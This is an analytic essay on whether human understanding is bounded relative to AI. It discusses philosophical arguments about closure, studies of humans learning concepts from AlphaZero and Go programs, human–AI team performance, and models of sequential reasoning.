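In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Daniel Dennett used Chomsky's own linguistics to argue against closure, the view that some ideas are beyond human understanding. Chomsky holds that people can, in principle, parse an unlimited number of sentences. If there is a best account of consciousness, someone could presumably write it down as a series of sentences. Dennett asks why people who can understand every sentence couldn't understand the whole series. He also points out that a monkey isn't baffled by electrons, because it can't understand the question,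 whereas we understand the questions whose answers are supposed to be beyond us.

Neither point is decisive. Parsing a sentence is only part of understanding it, and the book on consciousness might depend on thousands of new concepts, each defined in terms of others. If there are questions we can't ask, we would be no more aware of them than monkeys are of electrons.

Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry draw a more useful distinction in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017). We may be able to represent a theory, with the help of notation, instruments and other people, even if we can't grasp it intuitively. For example, no one can picture a four-dimensional cube. But a student can label its 16 corners with the four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and find its 32 edges by joining every two strings that differ in exactly one digit. The student can then prove many things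 about the cube without being able to picture it.

Vlerick and Boudry's reply undermines the comparison with rats, because rats have no algebra or teachers. It also casts doubt on treating bafflement as evidence that people could never understand an idea, because quantum mechanics still baffles physicists who use it every day. But some people would say that those physicists can only calculate and don't fully understand the theory. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how much representing something correctly differs from understanding it.

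### Following every step

Suppose a six-year-old who can recognise shapes has a box of cards and one rule: if you have a card showing a shape, and another card with an arrow from that shape to a second shape, you may put down the second shape. On the table are a square, a card with an arrow from square to circle, and a card with an arrow from circle to triangle. The child puts down a circle and then a triangle.

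Suppose the square stands for "this number ends in 0", the circle for "this number is divisible by 10" and the triangle for "this number is divisible by 5". The child has proved that the number is divisible by 5 without knowing what division is. With a few more rules and enough cards, the child could check any formal proof, including one from a branch of mathematics they have never studied.

The child can do every logical operation the proof requires, but couldn't spot a false card in the box or explain what the triangle was for. Nor could the child reconstruct the argument if the cards were lost, or use its idea on a new problem. Someone who understood the proof could do most of these things, even if they had forgotten some of the steps.

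In 1980, the philosopher John Searle described a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written instructions. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, instructions and notes does.

On either view, the hardware half of Deutsch's argument can't establish the software half. A person with unlimited paper can run any program, including one for an AI that understands something new. If Searle is right, running the program produces no understanding. If his critics are right, the system understands, but the person turning the pages may know as little as the child with the cards.

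Deutsch can reply that people could add the new hardware to their own brains a little at a time, until its thoughts were theirs. They might then understand the new idea but be unable to explain it to anyone who hadn't done the same, just as an engineer can't explain semiconductors to a six-year-old.

Many adults are in a position like the child's when they accept a proof that a computer has checked. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and in many of these programs a small core does all the checking. A reader who can't follow the proof still gains a very good reason to believe the theorem, and can use it to prove others. But they have to trust the core and make sure the formal statement means what they think it means, since a flawless proof doesn't help if someone has defined a term wrongly.

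A computer proof can show people that a theorem is true without helping them understand why. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly two thousand cases. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant could check from start to finish. This removed most of the remaining doubt, but the proof was still too long to hold in mind. The mathematician William Thurston had written in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof came from a wish to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem itself.

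Anyone can at least understand the question about maps. But if an AI proved a theorem about concepts that people couldn't form, we couldn't tell what its formal statement meant. We would know only that one string of symbols followed from others. That would be much closer to what McGinn meant by closure than a proof that is just very long.

### Differences between people

Some people seem to understand far more than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone can understand everything. Patel argues in *Contra David Deutsch on AI* (2022) that the theory of universal explainers fails because "it cannot explain why some animals are smart and some humans are stupid". In the interview, he said that between 21 and 24% of Americans had scored at the lowest level of the National Adult Literacy Survey, and that people at this level can't find the expiry date on a driving licence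 or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could really explain quantum computing.

Deutsch accepts that severe brain damage can prevent someone from learning such things. But he thinks a difficulty shared by a fifth of the population must be a matter of knowledge and motivation. He mentions Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. When Deutsch's relatives were forced to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks people who can't read a licence are in effect from another culture, and would have to learn much more than reading before they could learn quantum computing.

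The literacy survey supports Deutsch more than Patel's summary suggests. According to its 1993 report, many people at the lowest level could total an entry on a deposit slip. A quarter of the people at that level were immigrants who may still have been learning English, 62% had not finished school, and 19% had trouble seeing print. We can infer very little from these figures about what the same people could have learned in better circumstances.

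Studies of twins are harder for him to explain. Patel said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as one person's scores on different days. That is slightly higher than the Minnesota study found. The study, which Thomas Bouchard and colleagues published in 1990, reported correlations between 0.69 and 0.78 on its main measures for twins raised apart, and 0.88 for twins raised together. But even a correlation of 0.69 is difficult to explain if differences in intelligence come only from what people have learned and what they want.

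Deutsch suggested that parents might unknowingly respond to some trait that the twins share, and that this treatment might affect IQ. For example, IQ might depend on how well adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but it is a bad explanation by his own standard, because the trait, the age and the treatment could all be changed and the explanation would fit equally well. His appeal to motivation has the same weakness, because "they didn't want to enough" would fit any failure to learn. Patel thought it mysterious that people would choose exactly the jobs and test results that a less able person would get.

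Deutsch's claim that a correlation doesn't show what causes it is easier to defend. He also grants that some of the mind's software may be genetic, but denies that this makes it unchangeable.

He may not have needed to resist the twin evidence. Most IQ tests measure what someone can do in an hour or two. Suppose genes account for most of the differences in scores by affecting how fast people learn and how much they can keep in mind. Those differences in rate wouldn't show that a low scorer could never understand quantum computing, given unlimited time and a patient teacher. But if that person needed five hundred years of lessons, being able to understand it eventually would make no difference to their life.

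If universality is all or nothing, there must be a threshold where it begins. Deutsch places nearly everyone without a brain defect above it, and he guesses that even an ape could run a human mind if someone could rewire its brain in enough detail. But the threshold might fall within the normal human range. That would not be very surprising, because if it were far below us, another species might have crossed it first and started doing science.

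But then some healthy people would not be universal explainers, even though they could hold conversations, raise children and tell stories, and they wouldn't notice that they lacked anything. Everyone else would then have less reason to be confident that there was no further threshold above them.

Perhaps there is no threshold, and people differ in how many ideas they can combine at once. In that case, a limit on memory could limit which theories someone can understand. Writing down the parts of a theory would help only where it lets the reader see how they fit together.

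### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers can test whether people can learn an idea that a machine has found and people haven't, though no experiment can give them unlimited time to learn it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) did this with some of the world's best chess players in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into lists of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, v, one for each number in a list of activations, z. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives v·z, which measures how strongly the concept is present.

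To find concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that it had considered. If the activations after t moves are z⁺ₜ in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ in a worse one, they looked for weights such that

v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step, while keeping the sum of the sizes of the weights as small as possible. This favours concepts that involve few of the numbers. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

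They then tested whether each concept could be taught. The pupil was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. The requirement for such a pupil removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They discarded another 27.1% of the concepts left after this stage because these did not match AlphaZero's games clearly better than human games.

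Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, with no explanation in words. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
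|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later and gain an advantage. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept at first, but solved two of four new ones after studying AlphaZero's play.

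This is good evidence that the best players can learn at least some new things from AlphaZero, but weaker evidence that they learned these particular concepts. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves, but think this is less likely for people who look for unusual ideas all the time.

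The study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because it tested only concepts that another network had already learned. The rule also excluded concepts that earlier versions of AlphaZero already knew, so the 97.6% figure doesn't measure how many were unteachable. After the lessons, more than half of the grandmasters' answers still differed from AlphaZero's, but their study time was fixed, and more might have helped.

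*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although AlphaZero had never seen a game between people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level and found less resemblance to human concepts in its deeper layers. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65% in the deeper ones.

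Putting a chess program's reasons into words is harder still. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models why one move was better than another. Each answer had to be a simple condition, such as a player having a pawn on a certain square. A good condition would be true in later positions where the player kept the advantage and false in those where the player had lost it, including positions that looked almost the same. A perfect explanation would score 100%. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%, mostly because it picked out superficial details of the board. After building a set of general chess ideas by testing them on 200,000 positions, it scored 29.6%.

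Across all the models tested, fifteen titled players preferred the second method's explanations to the first's in 60% of 232 choices. With so few players, the true figure could plausibly be 50%. A strong human teacher might write better explanations. But at present, it is much easier for people to follow a chess program's moves than to state the ideas behind them.

### Finding an idea and learning it

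People may be able to learn ideas that they would almost never have found on their own. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested this with 1,155 people. Participants chose ten moves through a network in which each link added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each.

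In groups with only people, one of 600 participants discovered this strategy, and four others learned it from that person. A learning program found it within five minutes, but it could practise on 1,000 networks in that time, while people managed six. Fifteen other groups started with a generation of five people and three of these programs. Each later generation could see the scores of several earlier players and choose one to learn from. In nine of the fifteen groups, people were still using the strategy four generations later. About 30% to 50% of the people in the mixed groups, depending on the generation, described it in their own words.

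Deutsch's dog can't get out of the bush because it has no concept of making matters worse for a while. Nearly everyone in the human groups missed the same idea, but many people could use it and explain it once they had seen it. Deutsch's theory requires this kind of difference between people and animals. The result supports the theory only modestly, though, because Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that people could learn the answer, which fits in a sentence. They contrast it with AlphaFold, which hasn't yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

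Go is a much larger test. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top player, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go", as *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019) recounts. Players then began to study with similar programs. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016.

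The players seem to have done more than memorise the programs' moves. The 60% or so of their moves that differed from KataGo's choice also got better. So did moves after the twentieth, by which point 99% of games have departed from every earlier game in the records. Professionals also responded better when an opponent played a move that KataGo wouldn't have played.

Go players also became better at inventing moves. Before AlphaGo, the first new move in a game scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was 0.09 points.

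Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a natural experiment that supports the link between AI and improvement in Go. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But Bilalić and colleagues found that elite chess players improved steadily over four decades, with no clear jump after programs like AlphaZero appeared. One likely reason is that chess players had already been learning from superhuman programs for about twenty years.

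The change in Go may also have begun before AlphaGo. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence was fairly stable until 2007, then rose from 2008, soon after the first moderately strong Go programs appeared. It peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has remained high. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved, as the programs do. But when the position is even, professionals' error rate still rises through the late middle of the game as fights accumulate, while the programs' error rate seems to stay low. Professionals appear to have learned to play more complex positions, but not to handle them as reliably as the programs do.

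The best human Go players remain far behind AI. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025), no person has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard rating formula, a person rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. But when DeepMind made AlphaGo Zero's network play without looking ahead, its rating was only 3,055, well below the best people. Much of its lead therefore depends on looking ahead, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how many ideas about Go people have yet to understand.

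## If people build a better tool, is its ability theirs?

When a reader doubted that a person with a Go board could beat AlphaZero, Harth replied that people who can't look as far ahead as AlphaGo Zero can write a program that does it for them. Harth admitted that this might sound silly, but compared it to a language model that reaches superhuman general reasoning partly by writing short programs to handle some of the steps. No one would refuse to count those steps, Harth argued, so people should get credit for their programs too.

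Comparing a program to a tool is fair when the program does a small part of the job. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth argues that working out how to break a task into parts is usually the hardest part of it. If so, whoever breaks up the task and writes the programs deserves most of the credit. AlphaZero is a less clear case. Its programmers knew how to build it, but it learned which moves were good from its own practice and played Go better than any of them could.

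### Thinking outside the head

The best defence of Harth's reply comes from the philosophy of mind. In *The extended mind* (1998), Clark and Chalmers argue that thinking can happen partly outside the head. One of their examples is the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about a second. Using the rotation button takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, so players often press it just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant turned shapes as fast as the button does, we would call its work part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

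Clark and Chalmers also make a similar argument about belief. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers think that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They point out that Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant, can consult it easily, trusts what he finds there, and wrote the address down because he had accepted it at the time. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary for belief.

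Someone who always carried a Go program and trusted it enough to play whatever it recommended would meet the first three conditions. On this view, the player and the program could together count as one thinker, which could beat AlphaZero if the program was good enough.

Critics have replied that the comparison with an implant works equally well in reverse, since if a Go program on the table isn't part of the player's thinking, moving it inside the skull shouldn't change that. Clark and Chalmers also accept that one person's beliefs could be partly in another person's head, as in a very interdependent couple. A beginner who gets every move from a grandmaster through an earpiece relies on the grandmaster just as heavily, but few people would call the beginner a brilliant player.

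The philosopher Brie Gertler thinks this dispute is about more than words, because both sides agree that the boundary of the mind is also the boundary of the self. Clark and Chalmers accept that the self extends too, and regard Otto himself as a combination of a living body and outside resources. But even if they are right, the ability belongs to the combination. Otto can't find the museum without the notebook, and the player can't beat AlphaZero without the program. So anyone who uses the extended mind to argue that human intelligence has no ceiling is counting some machine intelligence as human.

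### What a mind can do by building another

Harth's reply treats two abilities as one. Bostrom calls what a mind can do itself its direct reach, and what it can do by first building something more capable its indirect reach. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his view that speed, collective and quality superintelligences differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks. A collective superintelligence, for example, is especially good at work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. But all three have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually lead to the others.

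The same reasoning applies to people. If people can build a superintelligence and give it a task, they can indirectly do whatever it can do, including whatever it could do by building something even better. The superintelligence could presumably do anything that people can. So people and the superintelligence can indirectly do the same things, and so can any other mind that can build a superintelligence.

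This assumes that the builders have enough time and materials, and that the machine will do what they ask. A superintelligence that ignored its builders would add nothing to what they could do.

Two beings can also have equal indirect reach and differ enormously in ability. If leaving descendants counted as building, the single-celled ancestors of people would have had the same indirect reach as physicists, given a few billion years.

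### Why the reply proves too much

If we count as human ability everything people could do with any machine they might build, including an AGI, then people can do whatever their AI can do. This holds for a pocket chess computer, and it would also hold for an AI that designed a cure for every disease in an afternoon by methods no one could follow. The claim that AI will never exceed human ability would then be true by definition, and we could learn nothing from it about how capable AI could become.

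The reply also implies that people can build things that exceed their own unaided ability, at least in Go, because Harth's imaginary person beats AlphaZero by building something that plays better than they do. Someone who believes in a human ceiling on AI therefore needs a separate argument that people could never do this for general reasoning. Harth doesn't offer one, and expects AI to outperform people eventually.

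A defender could answer that only modest tools should count, so a person may write a Go program but may not build an AGI and ask it to play Go. That rule is sensible, but it requires a way to decide which tools are modest.

### Experts with the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues use a cutoff date to decide which tools count. Their definition of superintelligence limits the experts competing with the system to the technology and textbooks of 2010. If there are 20,000 experts, they do 200,000 years of work in total over ten years, while the system gets about one year.

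The experts are still allowed to build tools. In ten years, a group of that size might well write an excellent Go program, so this standard counts roughly the kind of help Harth had in mind as part of human ability. But Genewein and colleagues judge that the group could not build a superintelligence in that time and have it solve the problem. This seems reasonable, since all the world's AI researchers, with steadily improving chips, had not built one by 2020. The choice of year is somewhat arbitrary but matters a great deal. If the experts could start with the technology of late 2026, they would have today's AI systems, and the system being compared with them would have to be far more capable to beat them.

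No one can hold this contest. Genewein and colleagues also consider a second definition, "human obsolescence", which researchers can at least test on a small scale. Under this definition, a system would count as a superintelligence if it did virtually as well alone as together with a large group of people. They prefer the first definition for two reasons. The second might be much harder to meet if people can keep using AI to amplify their own abilities long after AI has passed them. It could also mislead people into thinking that humans would no longer matter, although someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

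The second definition is more helpful for deciding who a tool's ability belongs to. Clark and Chalmers note that if we take away a tool, a person's performance drops, just as it would if we took away part of the brain. But if we take away the person instead and the machine does equally well, the person was adding nothing to the result, and it is hard to see why the ability should be theirs.

### Chess players with engines

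Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, set out the comparisons in symbols. Let P(H) be how well people perform alone, P(A) how well the AI performs alone, and P(H + A) how well they perform together. If P(H + A) is greater than P(H), the AI is helping the people. Synergy requires more, because the team has to beat whichever partner is stronger:

P(H + A) − max{P(H), P(A)} > 0

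When the AI is the stronger partner, this is the same as asking whether people add anything to it.

Chess players have been running a version of this test since 1998, when Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine. Freestyle tournaments followed, in which teams could combine several people and several engines. Shoresh (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, reports that between 2005 and 2008 teams of people and machines, known as centaurs, outperformed the best people and the best machines. Yet ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* dates the end of any meaningful contest between the best human player and an engine to around 2005. So for a few years, people who would have lost to an engine could still make it stronger. Some centaur players said they had learned where they were stronger than their program and where they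 were weaker.

According to Kasparov, skill in managing several engines could make up for weaker chess, so the most useful people on these teams weren't always the best players. Ciancarini and Pareschi also cite a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, who compared ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. Once strong engines were involved, traditional chess ability predicted results less well, and skill in choosing and tuning engines mattered more.

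As engines improved, draws became more common in correspondence chess, where players may use engines freely and can spend days or weeks on a move. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, reports that draws rose from 75% of games in the 25th world championship to 93% in the 30th. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports only one win in 120 games of the 32nd championship, excluding forfeits and an apparent slip in entering a move. A later count for the 33rd championship found 126 draws and no wins.

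Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins and fourteen draws. One win came from the slip and the other from an opponent who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards acknowledges "considerable fortune". But he has also described manoeuvring for 38 moves to make an opponent advance a pawn one square, a plan he says no computer would have found. That game was drawn, but if he is right, he added something to the engine's play.

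These results fit the idea that people now add very little, but they don't prove it, because no engine took part alone. Organisers could test it directly by entering an engine on the same hardware as everyone else, with a novice typing in its moves. Even that test might be inconclusive, because if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, a partner can't do much for an engine that almost never loses, however good the partner's ideas are.

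Shoresh simulated a team of two chess programs to look for remaining human advantages. Maia imitates the moves that people make, while Leela learned by playing against itself and is much stronger. The team showed a high potential for synergy, at least in principle. A network that learned to recognise each program's advantages, without any expertise in chess, outdid an expert. So a human style of play may still be useful to a superhuman engine. But the team included no people, which suggests that a machine could also supply the human style and decide when to use it.

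### Experiments outside chess

In most fields, AI has been superhuman for a much shorter time than in chess, if at all. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together on tasks such as classifying images or diagnosing disease. To compare results across tasks, the paper divides each difference in average score by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores vary.

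On average, the teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever partner was better. When people were better than the AI, the teams scored an average of 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI was better, they scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

An experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe, found both patterns with the same design and the same level of AI accuracy:

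| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems reviewed, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI at the wrong times.

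A team of people could avoid such losses by accepting every answer the AI gave. The score of 69% therefore shows that the participants managed the partnership badly, but it doesn't show that they knew nothing useful. They must have been right about some reviews that the AI got wrong, but this isn't enough to show useful knowledge, because random guesses would also be right about some of them. Out of 100 reviews, the AI gets 27 wrong, and a coin toss between "fake" and "genuine" would be right about half of those. Someone who always knew whether to follow the AI or the coin would score about 86%, but the improvement would come entirely from knowing which to follow. To improve on a better AI, people need some way of recognising its mistakes.

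The AI in most of these experiments was simpler than today's chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found and read the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results cover 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But only 54 of the 451 experiments also measured the AI alone, and in these the teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

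The 2026 review includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind the current ones. As AI improves, it will be the stronger partner more often, and in the 2024 review those were the cases where teams lost most. In the 2026 review, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing tasks this way could keep people useful, but the evidence is only a correlation, and no one knows how long people will remain better at some parts.

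Psychologists have found similar results for matching faces. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier experiments in which people used AI advice to judge whether two photographs showed the same person. The people with advice did not become more accurate than the AI in any of those experiments.

The experiments may still understate what people can add, because most gave them no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. A typical study gave participants one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. When participants received explanations of the AI's advice but no feedback, teams scored 0.31 standard deviations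 below the better partner. With both, teams scored 0.30 above it, though the uncertainty ranges from a loss of 0.18 to a gain of 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback while holding everything else constant, so something else may explain the difference. The centaur players, who knew their engines well, are also some evidence that experience helps.

Ciancarini and Pareschi describe a boundary between tasks where people still improve on AI and those where the stronger partner does at least as well alone. The boundary moves as machines improve. Once a machine is much better than people at making a decision, they are more likely to spoil its choice than improve it, though they may still help by setting goals, choosing tools or handling exceptions.

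Harth thought it plausible that teams of people and AI would outperform AI alone for a long time, though he wasn't sure. He imagined models that were good at a few steps of reasoning working with people who could manage many. That division of labour already looks less secure than it did in early 2025. Genewein and colleagues mention, for example, that AI has made it possible to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

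### Extending an ability and replacing it

Pen and paper extend a person's own ability. Someone who multiplies 347 by 86 on paper does every step, and the paper stores the intermediate results. Good notation also makes the steps easier, since long multiplication would be much harder in Roman numerals, but the person still has to know the method.

A calculator replaces a person's arithmetic. But an accountant with a calculator still has to decide which figures to add and notice when a total looks wrong. The calculator does the accountant's arithmetic and extends their ability to do accounting. Whether a tool extends or replaces human ability therefore depends partly on which ability we ask about.

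Whether the ability is theirs also depends on how people use the tool. A Go player who copies a program's moves is letting the program choose. A professional who studies with the same program and then plays without it has become a better player, as have the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish these uses by whether the machine contributes at the moment of decision or earlier, with the person later deciding alone.

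Clark and Chalmers think that a tool we can always rely on belongs with the abilities we carry everywhere in our brains and bodies, though they grant that those abilities are interesting in their own right. Their early example is an engineer who never goes anywhere without a slide rule. They would reject the rule that an ability is ours only if we keep it when the tool is gone, because Otto would lose his memories along with his notebook just as a person can lose memories to a brain injury. Whether to count the slide rule depends on whether we want to know what human brains can do or what engineers can do. Both are reasonable questions, which is one reason people disagree about the boundary.

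Removing the person instead of the tool doesn't give a fixed boundary either. The same skills that let a centaur player (a person playing chess with an engine's help) improve on the engine's moves in 2006 might add nothing to a modern engine, because engines have improved.

A calculator is an accountant's tool because the accountant chooses the method and notices when the answer looks wrong. AGI is the hardest case because it could do both, as well as carry out the method. If someone asked an AGI for a cure for a disease and it found one, the person would have contributed the choice of goal. Although that choice may matter more than anything else in the process, a patient who asks a doctor for a cure makes the same choice, and we don't conclude that the patient knows medicine.

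## How far does more time take people and AI systems in practice?

Nobody has unlimited time, so we need to know how much people and AI systems gain from another hour, month or century. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, Harth placed people and AI on a single scale by how many steps of reasoning they could string together. His remark about indefinite progress referred to this scale, which he used in February 2025 to argue that AGI was probably more than ten years away.

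### Harth's model

Harth thinks the brain does intellectual work with two parts. One generates thoughts unconsciously, and we notice only the ideas that pop into our heads. The other assesses those thoughts, as when someone mulls over a plan and gradually realises that it is worse than it looked. He thinks large language models have only the first part. He credits Sarah Constantin with noticing that GPT-2, an early language model, wrote like a person who was tired and not paying attention.

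On this model, the old argument about the village idiot and Einstein was right about generating thoughts, where AI went from worse than people to better in a few years. But AI's overall performance rose much less, because it improved more slowly at assessing them. Harth thinks most tests don't show this, since people tend to see the answer to an IQ question at once or not at all.

Assessment matters most for sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, so no one can guess the answer at once. Harth's example is a puzzle about seven numbered cards in a circle. Four cards in a row each have two neighbours whose numbers match each other, and the other three each have neighbours whose numbers differ. The task is to work out what the seven numbers could be.

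Number the cards 1 to 7 and let cards 2 to 5 be the four in a row.

1. The neighbours of card 2 match, so cards 1 and 3 are the same.
2. The neighbours of card 3 match, so cards 2 and 4 are the same.
3. The neighbours of card 4 match, so cards 3 and 5 are the same.
4. The neighbours of card 5 match, so cards 4 and 6 are the same.

Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore share one number, and cards 2, 4 and 6 share another. The conditions on the remaining cards require these two numbers and the number on card 7 to all be different, so 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2 works.

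In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed an answer to the puzzle and got it wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but usually still failed. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 and the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek were checking their conclusions and starting again if they found a mistake. One DeepSeek model found the key idea several times and still submitted a wrong answer, while another, R1, solved the puzzle. Harth shows only one or two attempts by each system at a single puzzle, so these results illustrate his model but are weak evidence for it.

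He divides sequential reasoning into three types, each of which includes the next:

- Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, such as seeing that a chess move allows checkmate.
- Type B is sequential reasoning whose correctness is hard to verify.
- Type C is coming up with a new concept that makes a problem easier to think about.

Harth thinks long research projects depend mainly on new concepts, which let people skip steps. People are bad at long calculations, but a short proof can rely on concepts that took hundreds or thousands of steps to build. He says GPT-4 could write such a proof only because "it inherited 99% of the work" from the people who developed the concepts.

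On his scale, o3 and DeepSeek could manage about four consecutive steps, and people were at infinity, but only in the sense that they could keep making progress if they had infinite time. He says that he made up the numbers, and that getting from zero steps to one may have been more than half of the difficulty. He thinks that to qualify as AGI, an AI has to outperform what a smart person can work out in ten years, which is very different from what the same person can work out in ten minutes. Even with smooth progress, he expected this to take more than a decade. But he allowed that sequential reasoning might be "a single trick", in which case AI could go from four steps to a thousand in two years.

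The scale scores models by what they could do reliably at the time, which was roughly four, but scores people by what they could do eventually, which it puts at infinity. One reader pointed out that people without paper or colleagues can take very few steps before making a mistake. Harth accepts that a model with only a thought generator could in principle do any sequential reasoning by writing down each step and reading it back before the next. So the models lacked reliability, but their reach may have been as unlimited as ours.

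### Mistakes in long chains

Suppose a reasoner gets each step right with probability p, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance of getting n steps right is then p^n. If p is 99%, the reasoner has an even chance of getting 69 steps right, but only about one chance in 23,000 of getting a thousand right.

Harth told a reader that he expected the difficulty of an argument to grow exponentially with its length. He thought models might learn to do one more step reliably every few months. The reader thought the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every four months. Even if each doubling took six months, task length would grow from half an hour to 64 hours in seven doublings, or three and a half years.

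The reader's view is more plausible if the reasoner can catch its own mistakes. Suppose it checks every step, notices 99% of its errors and redoes those steps. Only about one accepted step in 10,000 is now wrong, so it has an even chance of completing about 6,900 steps without an error. If it missed only one error in a thousand, that would rise to roughly 69,000 steps. Harth similarly argues that someone who thinks about a problem for a month will make many mistakes, but these hardly affect the result if they reliably notice them.

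In some subjects, a computer program can check the reasoning. A proof assistant catches practically every invalid step, and a test can show at once whether code runs. No program can check a research plan or a theory of consciousness this way, so Harth's distinction between reasoning that is easy to verify and reasoning that isn't may predict AI's progress better than his count of steps.

### What longer thinking can't fix

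Another reader objected to Harth's assumption about people. The reader said that for most problems, each extra step of human reasoning adds less than the last, and that no amount of thinking removes a forecaster's biases.

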